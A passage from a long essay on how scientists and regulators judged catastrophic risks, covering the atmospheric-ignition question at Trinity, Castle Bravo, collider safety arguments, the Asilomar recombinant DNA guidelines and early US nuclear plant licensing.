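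Because they didn't know the gain, they deliberately overestimated it. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch, which gives a cross-section (the target area that one nucleus presents to another) of about 2 barns. The largest cross-section physicists had measured when firing neutrons at nitrogen was about an eighth of a barn. They also assumed that every reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts, the most this kind of reaction can yield, and that all of this energy stays where it is produced.

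Even on these assumptions, the losses were always larger than the gains. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reprints, says the authors found that figure uncomfortably low. Wiescher and Langanke write that real nuclear explosions heat the air to a few million degrees, and that fusion between nitrogen nuclei is very rare at that temperature.

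The safety margin was narrow for the cross-section but vast for the size of the bomb. The energy gain is proportional to the cross-section, so even at the worst temperature, the true cross-section would have had to be 60% larger than the assumed upper limit for the atmosphere to ignite. Ignition would also have required heating more than 1,000 cubic metres of air to that temperature, with a bomb far bigger than any then planned.

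*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* still allowed for a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way. It also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. It ends by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the analysis from first principles, and Wellerstein reports that they reached essentially the same conclusions. That year Alexander Zucker began building a particle accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to fire nitrogen nuclei at one another. He and Harry Reynolds found that the cross-section was too small to make igniting the atmosphere a credible threat, according to a history from Y-12, the plant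 that housed the machine. Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted this measurement in 1942, but it came more than six years after Trinity. In the 1970s scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require water with 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb larger than anyone could build.

### Who decided, and at what odds

The assessors were right about the physics by a wide margin, but the way they reached the decision is harder to defend. Ord points out that secrecy ruled out external review. The scientists also badly wanted the bomb for their country, which made them prone to motivated thinking. Ord also doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, was entitled to decide for everyone else that the checking had been good enough. The results didn't reach everyone even within the project. Bethe told Horgan that Compton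 never saw the calculations and continued to worry about the question.

The usual defence, that the United States was in a race with Germany, was strong in 1942, but Germany had surrendered before the Trinity test, as Baum notes. The Germans had a similar worry, but about fission. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain whether a chain reaction could be kept under control.

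In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck wrote that Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure had come out slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by the probability).

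The figure is not based on any known calculation. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2002) observes that LA-602 gives no probability of catastrophe and no basis for deriving one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Compton may never have said it at all. Nautilus notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood him. Kent replies that Compton never corrected the story, although it portrayed him as gambling with the human race. If Kent is right, the number is little guide to the actual risk, but it is some evidence of how much risk a senior official was willing to accept.

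The physicists' descriptions of the danger also changed. Time reported that soon after the war Bethe assured a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Thirty years later Bethe wrote in the same journal that ignition was "simply impossible". In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb and had a motive to make it look safe by comparison, but he would hardly have made this argument if he had thought the first calculation left no room for error.

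### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons, equivalent to 5 million tons of TNT. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an article from the time republished by the Future of Life Institute, gives 4 to 6 megatons, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, more than a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

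The designers had misjudged the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. They knew that neutrons hitting lithium-6 would produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily, but they treated lithium-7 as inert. Fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 as well, which made more tritium, and the lithium-7 supplied more of the energy than the lithium-6 did.

The bigger explosion spread fallout over a much larger area. It irradiated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one crew member died. Several hundred people suffered radioactive poisoning, according to the 1954 article.

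Ord uses Bravo to cast doubt on the earlier success. He argues that people should want the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation to be under 1%, yet the same laboratory later made a major error in a calculation it had worked on for much longer and with better knowledge of fusion. The comparison is only partly fair, because the Bravo team was making a best estimate, while LA-602 sought an upper limit. An upper limit protects against getting a number wrong, but not against leaving out a reaction altogether, which was the mistake at Bravo, and LA-602 concedes that its analysis may have missed some other way for the air to burn.

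### Three fears about colliders

Particle colliders drive beams of particles together at close to the speed of light. As the machines grew more powerful, some people worried about what the collisions might create. The debate focused on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which started in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, which started in 2008.

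One fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough disturbance could push a tiny region into a lower state, and the change would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

Another fear was that a collider would produce strange matter, which contains a kind of quark that ordinary matter lacks. Kent lists five conditions for it to destroy the Earth. Strange matter would have to be stable, small negatively charged lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to be able to exist, and the collider would have to make one. The strangelet would then have to survive while the surrounding matter slowed it down, and it would have to attract and absorb nuclei without limit. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing, though Kent adds that if those three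 held, the other two would be plausible.

The main worry about the LHC was black holes. Some theories implied that the machine could make microscopic ones. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, but nobody had ever observed that radiation. Two theorists had proposed using colliders to test whether it exists, and critics asked what would happen if it didn't exist.

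### The cosmic-ray argument

The best reassurance that colliders were safe came from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can reach. If such collisions could destroy a planet, the Moon should already have been destroyed. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983 to address the fear that a collider could trigger vacuum decay.

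The argument that colliders are safe because cosmic rays have not destroyed the Moon has a gap when applied to strangelets and black holes. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving at great speed and may pass through the Moon without reacting. Two beams that meet head-on in a collider could produce something almost at rest, which would have plenty of time to react.

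In 1999 Arnon Dar and colleagues tried to put a limit on the risk from strangelets by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space, where some of the products would be slow. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow these products further, newly forming stars would sweep them up, and any dangerous ones would make those stars explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to be common. Dar's team used this to calculate that the chance of a catastrophe at RHIC was below two in a billion for each year of operation.

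Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did something similar for black holes in 2008, shortly before the LHC started. Ord and colleagues praise their paper for including further arguments in case the first one fails. Giddings and Mangano first give reasons to think, based on several different theories, that small black holes evaporate. If they don't, black holes made by cosmic rays would usually carry an electric charge, which would slow them down and trap them in the Earth, and the Earth has survived. Only black holes that are stable but can also shed their charge could still be dangerous, and these two properties are hard to combine.

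In case that is wrong as well, Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast such a black hole would grow. In some versions of the theory, it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet. In the versions where it would grow quickly, cosmic rays would also be producing black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast ones. Those black holes would destroy the stars early, but astronomers can see old white dwarfs and neutron stars. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

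### Kent's objection

Kent objected that the reviewers had called their numbers reassuring without asking how small they needed to be, though he did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. A chance of at most two in a billion each year is at most two in 100 million over the ten years that Brookhaven planned to run the machine. With 6 billion people at stake, that means up to 120 expected deaths.

Brookhaven had also asked Wit Busza and three colleagues to review the risk. They used the Moon's survival to calculate several limits on the risk, which varied with how pessimistic their assumptions were. In the first version of their paper, they described a limit of one in 5,000 as part of "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the reassuring language and improved the calculation, but the most cautious new limit still allowed for up to 60,000 expected deaths. They said they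 were not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable, and they based their case for safety on theory.

Dar and colleagues had made a plainer mistake when they wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Their limit on the risk was two in 100 million for each ten-year run. Over 50 million such runs, those risks add up to 1, so their limit would be compatible with the near-certain destruction of the Earth.

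These figures are all upper limits, as Kent stresses, and the true risk may well be zero. But if someone offers a limit as sufficient reason to go ahead, the limit itself has to be low enough. Kent compared the limits with the standards that governments apply to radiation hazards. To be consistent with those standards, the risk would have to be no more than about one in a million billion per year, even if future generations were given no weight. None of the limits drawn from astronomy was nearly that low.

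### When the argument itself is wrong

There is a further difficulty with very small numbers. When experts calculate that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, they mean that it is one in a billion if their reasoning is right. Argument failure is the possibility that the reasoning is wrong. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for the statement that the argument is sound. Then

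P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the chance that the argument has a serious flaw is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, to the risk. This makes the total about a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

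A smaller calculated probability of disaster would barely lower the total risk in the example. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of less than 10^−40. Using that figure in the example instead of one in a billion still gives a total of one in ten million.

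Ord and colleagues think that one chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw is probably too low an estimate. One statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their result. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

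In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival doesn't show whether planet-destroying disasters are rare or common. They repaired the argument using the date the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. From this they calculated that the risk was less than one in a trillion per year.

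This episode supports the formula but also shows that its weakest part is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe when the argument is flawed. Here the argument was flawed, but its conclusion held. The same happened with ignition, where later work replaced crude assumptions with measurements and found a lower risk. P(X|not A) may therefore be very small, but nobody knows how small. The table keeps the other two numbers from the example and uses the 6.5 billion people alive in 2008.

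| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 million | 13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 660 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 65,000 |

Ord and colleagues use the one in 1,000 row in their own example. For the LHC, they used an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths and supposed that only one in 10,000 safety arguments of that quality is seriously flawed. The chance of catastrophe given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a value that low without further argument, and they wanted more analysis before the machine started. Many physicists would say that 0.15% is absurdly high for a disaster that requires several unlikely things to be true at once. The formula can't resolve that disagreement, but it shows that the disagreement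 matters far more than the difference between 10^−9 and 10^−40.

### Would this block all research?

Every argument might be wrong, so the formula never gives a risk of exactly zero. If the feared loss is large enough, any remaining risk can look unacceptable, and a critic could use this reasoning to stop almost anything. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary thief who gets what he wants by threatening an enormous harm that almost certainly won't happen.

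Ord and colleagues answer this objection with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but nobody knows of a way it could. *Not* dropping it is therefore just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which applies lessons from the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster to AI, argues instead that the objection is irrelevant when the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

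Neither reply fully covers colliders. The probabilities are tiny, but the critics could describe a mechanism, so the pencil example doesn't help. A better answer is that modest effort can reduce the remaining risk. If three arguments for safety each had a one in 100 chance of failing, and failed independently, the chance that all three would fail would be one in a million. Giddings and Mangano's layers of argument are therefore more useful than a longer calculation of any one of them. The layers aren't fully independent, since the same two people wrote them all and some of the physics is shared, but an error about Hawking radiation would not affect the evidence from old stars. Reviewers can also look specifically for omissions, which the Bravo designers failed to do with lithium-7. As experts search for omissions and find none, the reason to delay an experiment weakens.

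### Can a project review itself?

Most of the people able to check these calculations wanted the experiments to go ahead. Mangano worked at CERN, and Busza led one of the teams that were going to use RHIC. This doesn't make their physics wrong, and insiders have raised concerns and corrected mistakes. An insider raised the alarm in 1942, and Busza's group corrected its paper. Outsiders can also be badly wrong. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, relied on Buck's article to revive the fear that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and weapons physicists easily refuted him.

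Having a stake in the outcome does more damage when reviewers choose which possibilities to leave out or decide how small a risk is small enough. To address the first problem, Ord suggests that the Manhattan Project could have set up a "red team" to make the strongest possible case against the test, and a separate group to analyse the problem from scratch. Wartime secrecy would have allowed both. This would have been only a partial remedy, because both groups would still have worked for the people building the bomb, but it would have required few resources.

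Deciding how much risk to accept doesn't require a nuclear physicist. Kent proposed that society should agree on a limit well before any risky experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should debate whether it meets the limit. With a limit fixed beforehand, reviewers could not have called a risk of one in 5,000 comfortable. RHIC had no such limit. As Kent understood it, the US government approved the experiments on the basis of the first version of Busza's paper, and nobody asked it to reconsider after the authors had withdrawn their assurances. In October 2002 Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to the first version.

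## Recombinant DNA: scientists pause their own research

In July 1974, eleven molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments until someone had evaluated the hazards. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere had kept building the bomb while they checked, but the biologists paused their work. The pause ended with a conference at Asilomar, California, which became the standard example of scientists governing themselves.

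### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to bacterial DNA. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the combined DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so that the bacteria would copy the viral genes. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, though millions of people had received it by accident in early polio vaccines with no apparent harm.

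Mertz described the plan that June during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. One of the instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene through the human population. Pollack and a colleague also drafted a letter to *Nature* and *Science*, arguing that nobody should do unnecessary dangerous experiments. They never sent it, because they feared retaliation from the laboratory's director, James Watson, according to Pollack and Cobb's *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (2022).

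Berg at first saw no real danger, but he consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment. Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Mertz made the combined DNA in 1972 and then sterilised it instead of putting it into bacteria. Berg later had his staff's blood tested for antibodies to SV40. They all had the antibodies, a sign of exposure to the virus, but nobody had fallen ill.

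One laboratory's restraint couldn't keep others from doing such experiments, because the technique was getting much easier. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky ends" on the DNA it cuts, so any two pieces cut with it will join. By March 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco had used the enzyme to combine bacterial genes and grow them in *E. coli*. By October they and another of Berg's students had done the same with frog DNA.

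When Boyer described the early results at a conference in June 1973, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Their letter appeared in *Science* that September.

### A pause without legal force

The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee, which met in April 1974. Berg remembered one member, Norton Zinder, saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments. In July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists to defer two kinds of work: giving bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. They also asked the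 National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to appoint an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

*Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) reports that scientists everywhere seem to have followed the moratorium, although nobody could enforce it. In the unilateralist's curse model, one scientist who doesn't comply is enough to defeat this kind of restraint, so the moratorium's success needs explaining. Few laboratories had the skill to break it, and Boyer and Cohen, who were among the best placed to do so, had signed the letter. The request also covered only some experiments and lasted just seven months.

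### Four days at Asilomar

The conference met from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, of whom 83 came from US institutions, 51 came from abroad and 21 were journalists. The organisers had invited people who did this research or planned to, along with experts on its hazards.

The scientists disagreed sharply. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without the categorical restrictions that one panel had proposed. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, was the only member of the animal virus panel who wanted researchers to wait for safer carriers before resuming work with animal virus DNA. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, promoted a way to satisfy both sides by breeding bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside a laboratory. One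 group stayed up late and had designed a safer virus on paper by morning.

On the third evening, lawyers explained how courts might hold the scientists liable for accidents. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started. The next day they voted to resume most work under safeguards, and only four or five people opposed the final statement.

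The central principle of *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement advised starting with strict standards and changing them as knowledge improved. It acknowledged that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first". The experiments that scientists had deferred as too risky were also the ones most likely to show how risky they were.

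### Matching containment to hazard

The NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules. On 23 June 1976, NIH issued full guidelines, which combined two kinds of barrier.

Physical containment had four levels. P1 meant the ordinary good practice of a microbiology laboratory. P2 added equipment such as safety cabinets for procedures that throw droplets into the air. A P3 laboratory had lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air flowed in rather than out. P4 was for the most dangerous permitted work, which scientists did through glove ports in airtight cabinets inside an isolated facility.

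Biological containment depended on the bacterium and the vector, the small piece of DNA or virus that carries foreign genes into the bacterium. EK1 meant *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not normally settle in the human gut, with vectors that seldom move to other bacteria. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium or the vector until no more than one in 100 million bacteria could preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. For example, they could make the bacteria sensitive to bile or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm the same degree of weakness.

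Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, sets out the combinations for each type of experiment. These are the main ones for putting unsorted fragments of another organism's DNA into *E. coli*:

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Harmless plants | P2 | EK1 |
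| Frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates, including humans | P4, or P3 with the stronger biological level | EK2 with P4, or EK3 with P3 |

The levels rose with the chance that the fragments contained something harmful to people, such as a hidden virus. A researcher who had purified a single harmless gene could drop one level on either scale. For bird DNA, the reduced requirement was P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1. Some experiments were banned, including those using DNA from dangerous pathogens or genes for potent toxins, and any deliberate release into the environment.

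Weakened bacteria offer protection even when a careless worker defeats a safety cabinet. If a worker swallowed 1,000 EK2 bacteria, the limit of one in 100 million would leave about a one in 100,000 chance that the foreign DNA would persist. At the same limit, a spill of ten litres, at a billion bacteria per millilitre, could leave 100,000 survivors. Culture volume therefore mattered even with weakened bacteria, and the guidelines normally allowed no more than ten litres of a culture whose foreign DNA was known to make something harmful.

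To get an NIH grant under this system, researchers had to estimate the hazard and name the containment they would use. A committee at their institution certified the facilities, and NIH's reviewers checked the researchers' judgement before any money arrived. The guidelines ranked the hazards but gave no probability for any of them. NIH also published the *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) late, in September, eleven weeks after it had issued the guidelines.

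### The argument in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are in Cambridge, a densely populated city. A Harvard biologist argued in The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (1976) that no crowded city was suitable for the work. The biologist cited a report for NIH that counted 423 infections and three deaths in 25 years at the Fort Detrick laboratories in Maryland, where containment was supposed to be as careful as possible.

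In 1976 the city council called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at both universities and appointed a review board. Its members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed the next month.

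The board relied on what experts told it, so its approval is weak evidence that the biology was right. Unlike the people living near the Trinity test, its members were asked about a risk they would bear. Their approval shows that people in that position, with no grants to protect, could accept nearly the same rules as the scientists had written.

### Testing the original fear

In June 1977, experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what scientists knew about *E. coli* K-12. They agreed that it was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Around the same time, biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria can't remove, so a bacterium that picked up a natural animal gene usually couldn't use it.

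Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH tested Pollack's fear more directly. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice and causes tumours in newborn rodents but doesn't appear to infect people, so mice could stand in for humans at little risk to the staff. Even so, the work required the highest containment. Time's *Doomsday* reported in 1977 that "worst case" experiments with animal tumour viruses would begin that summer in a sealed trailer behind barbed wire.

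Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, first tested the viral DNA by itself for comparison. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice, and mice that ate the DNA did not become infected. In the main tests, the researchers gave mice live, weakened *E. coli* carrying polyoma's entire genome, by mouth or by injection, and no mice became infected. Purified DNA containing two joined copies of the genome could cause some infections when injected, but it was far less infectious than the virus.

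These results are good evidence against the danger that Pollack had described. Putting this tumour virus into a gut bacterium made it much less dangerous. But the team tested only one virus in one bacterial species, so the results provide little evidence about toxin genes or antibiotic resistance.

NIH made its first major relaxation of the guidelines on 22 December 1978, when it lowered containment levels for most experiments and exempted those it considered least hazardous. Israel and colleagues did not publish their baseline measurements until March 1979, and NIH proposed a formal programme of risk-assessment experiments only the following month. Officials may have heard early results, but the published case for the first relaxation rested mainly on expert judgement about *E. coli* K-12. The polyoma work gave firmer support to the later changes. NIH then amended the guidelines roughly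 every three months and issued revised versions on 29 January 1980, 1 July 1981, 21 April 1982 and 27 August 1982. By August 1982, many more experiments were exempt and fewer needed advance approval.

### Is Asilomar a model?

The scientists acted before anyone had been hurt, and they turned a vague fear into specific precautions. They also said at the start that the precautions should change with the evidence, and NIH later changed them. In effect, the guidelines worked like Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, in which a regulator lets developers go further as it learns more. Scientists learned little about the hazards during the seven-month pause; most of the learning came afterwards, from research under containment.

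One objection is that the scientists were judging their own research. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) reported that Stanford's biochemists held about $1.4 million in NIH grants for recombinant DNA work, and Harvard's researchers about $529,000. Rowe served on the committee that advised NIH on the guidelines, and Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods during the moratorium. Self-interest should have made the rules too lax, but they turned out stricter than necessary. Sundaram asks whether the scientists were strict to head off harsher regulation from outside. If so, some of the caution that admirers credit to self-governance came from the threat of regulation.

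The organisers' omissions are a more serious problem. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by excluding military uses and the genetic engineering of humans from discussion. The committee considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over research, but did not. The activist group Science for the People circulated a letter demanding public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, called the outcome "a technical fix".

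A narrow agenda probably made it possible to reach agreement in four days. But safety cabinets cannot stop a government that wants to release a pathogen, so the rules covered accidents and not deliberate misuse. The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, at Asilomar in February 2025, put biological weapons on the agenda.

At first the rules bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), though other federal agencies soon adopted them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house. Companies could comply voluntarily, and 51 had registered their safety committees with NIH by 1983. Britain wrote its own guidelines, which did not ban any experiment outright.

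Commercial competition strained even the binding rules. In early 1977, a San Francisco group racing to clone the insulin gene used a vector that NIH had not yet certified. Yi writes that the researchers kept working with the resulting bacteria after discovering the breach and destroyed them only later. An observer in Boyer's laboratory found that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

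Boyer's new company, Genentech, found a legal way round the rules. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, so its scientists had the gene built from chemicals instead. This may count in the guidelines' favour, because an artificial gene contains no hidden virus, and so the company avoided the hazard behind the restrictions as well as the restrictions themselves.

It is hard to know whether the safeguards would have worked if the danger had been real. By 1983 researchers had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm, so the safeguards were never tested against the failure they were built to prevent. The antibodies in Berg's staff, the infections at Fort Detrick and the breach in San Francisco are reasons to doubt the physical barriers. Much would have depended on the weakened bacteria, whose protection did not require anyone to follow a procedure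 correctly. Scientists who study dangerous pathogens often can't weaken them in this way, because they want to study the organism's ability to survive and spread.

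## Nuclear power plants: building ahead of the safety analysis

The biologists at Asilomar wrote their rules while only a few laboratories could do the work. In the 1960s, by contrast, American electricity companies ordered dozens of nuclear plants several times larger than any then running. Government regulators let them build before anyone had shown that emergency cooling would work at that size.

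### Permission to build first

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had two jobs, to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. Under a 1954 law, a company needed a construction permit from the AEC to build a plant and then an operating licence to load fuel. The AEC could grant the permit while safety questions were still open, as long as it had "reasonable assurance" that the finished plant would be safe. By the time a plant came up for its operating licence, its owner had already paid for most of it.

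In 1956 a group of companies applied to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), reported that there was too little information to say the plant would be safe there. The AEC granted the permit anyway, by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance explained that waiting for assurance "might delay a very important program", according to the official history by the AEC's regulatory successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee by law and making its reports public. In 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, but without a dangerous release of radioactivity.

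### Five times the size

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. The company expected to lose money on the plant but hoped to start a market, which it did. Utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Concern about air pollution from coal and the promise of cheaper power from bigger plants helped sales.

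Designs grew from 500 megawatts to 800 and then 1,000, although nobody had experience running units much above 200. Before Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors. Engineers called this "design by extrapolation", and it had seemed to work for coal plants.

The AEC's reviewers could not keep up. Between 1965 and 1970 their number grew by about 50% while their caseload grew by about 600%, so each had nearly five times as much work. The average construction permit review, a process one utility executive compared to the Spanish Inquisition, lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months.

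Size mattered because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, as the radioactive fragments in its fuel decay. A plant that delivers 1,000 megawatts of electricity makes about 3,000 megawatts of heat. If decay heat is 2% of that heat, operators must remove 60 megawatts, compared with 12 in a 200-megawatt plant. If they can't, the fuel melts. Experts had been confident that a small reactor's containment, the thick building around it, would hold in the radioactivity even then. But manufacturers had not enlarged their containments in proportion to their reactors.

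In 1966, while reviewing two large plants in Illinois and New York, the advisory committee realised that a molten core might melt through the reactor vessel and then the concrete floor. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after engineers' jokes that the core would head for China. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the dispute that followed. Some committee members wanted stronger containments and more varied safety systems. General Electric wanted to rely instead on emergency core cooling, the pumps and pipes that flood the core if the normal cooling water escapes.

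A task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert, reported in October 1967. It judged a meltdown improbable and emergency cooling reliable, but conceded that the containment might fail if the cooling did. The public's protection now depended mainly on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at near full scale.

### The nine-inch core

The AEC had been planning since the early 1960s to build a test reactor in Idaho that would simulate a loss of coolant. The project fell years behind, partly because the AEC diverted money from it to a new generation of reactors.

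In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers preparing for that reactor ran a much smaller experiment. They heated a mock core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break.

The mock core was nine inches long, while a real one was 144 inches, and the water followed a different path. The tests therefore did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a power plant. But engineers' methods for predicting such accidents had not predicted this result, and the AEC relied on those methods to license plants.

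The AEC withheld the results from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that in effect limited how hot reactors could run, before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Critics called for the 11 operating plants to close. The AEC held public hearings, which began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. Its own experts disagreed with one another in public. The final rule, issued in December 1973, made small but important changes to the interim rules.

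The Idaho reactor ran its first major loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than the models had predicted. As with the nitrogen measurements after the Trinity test, the evidence was reassuring but came years after the decision it should have informed. The AEC had also tried to avoid delay by settling the question quietly, but the hearings that followed were longer and more damaging than an early, open study would probably have been.

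### How to calculate the chance of a meltdown

Officials had always said a serious accident was extremely unlikely, but they could not say how unlikely. In 1957 an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) report estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people. An unpublished update in 1965 raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths. One contractor could show only that major accidents would happen no more often than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate ranged from one accident in 100 million years to one in ten million billion years. Wellock writes that the AEC's regulatory staff considered these figures useless.

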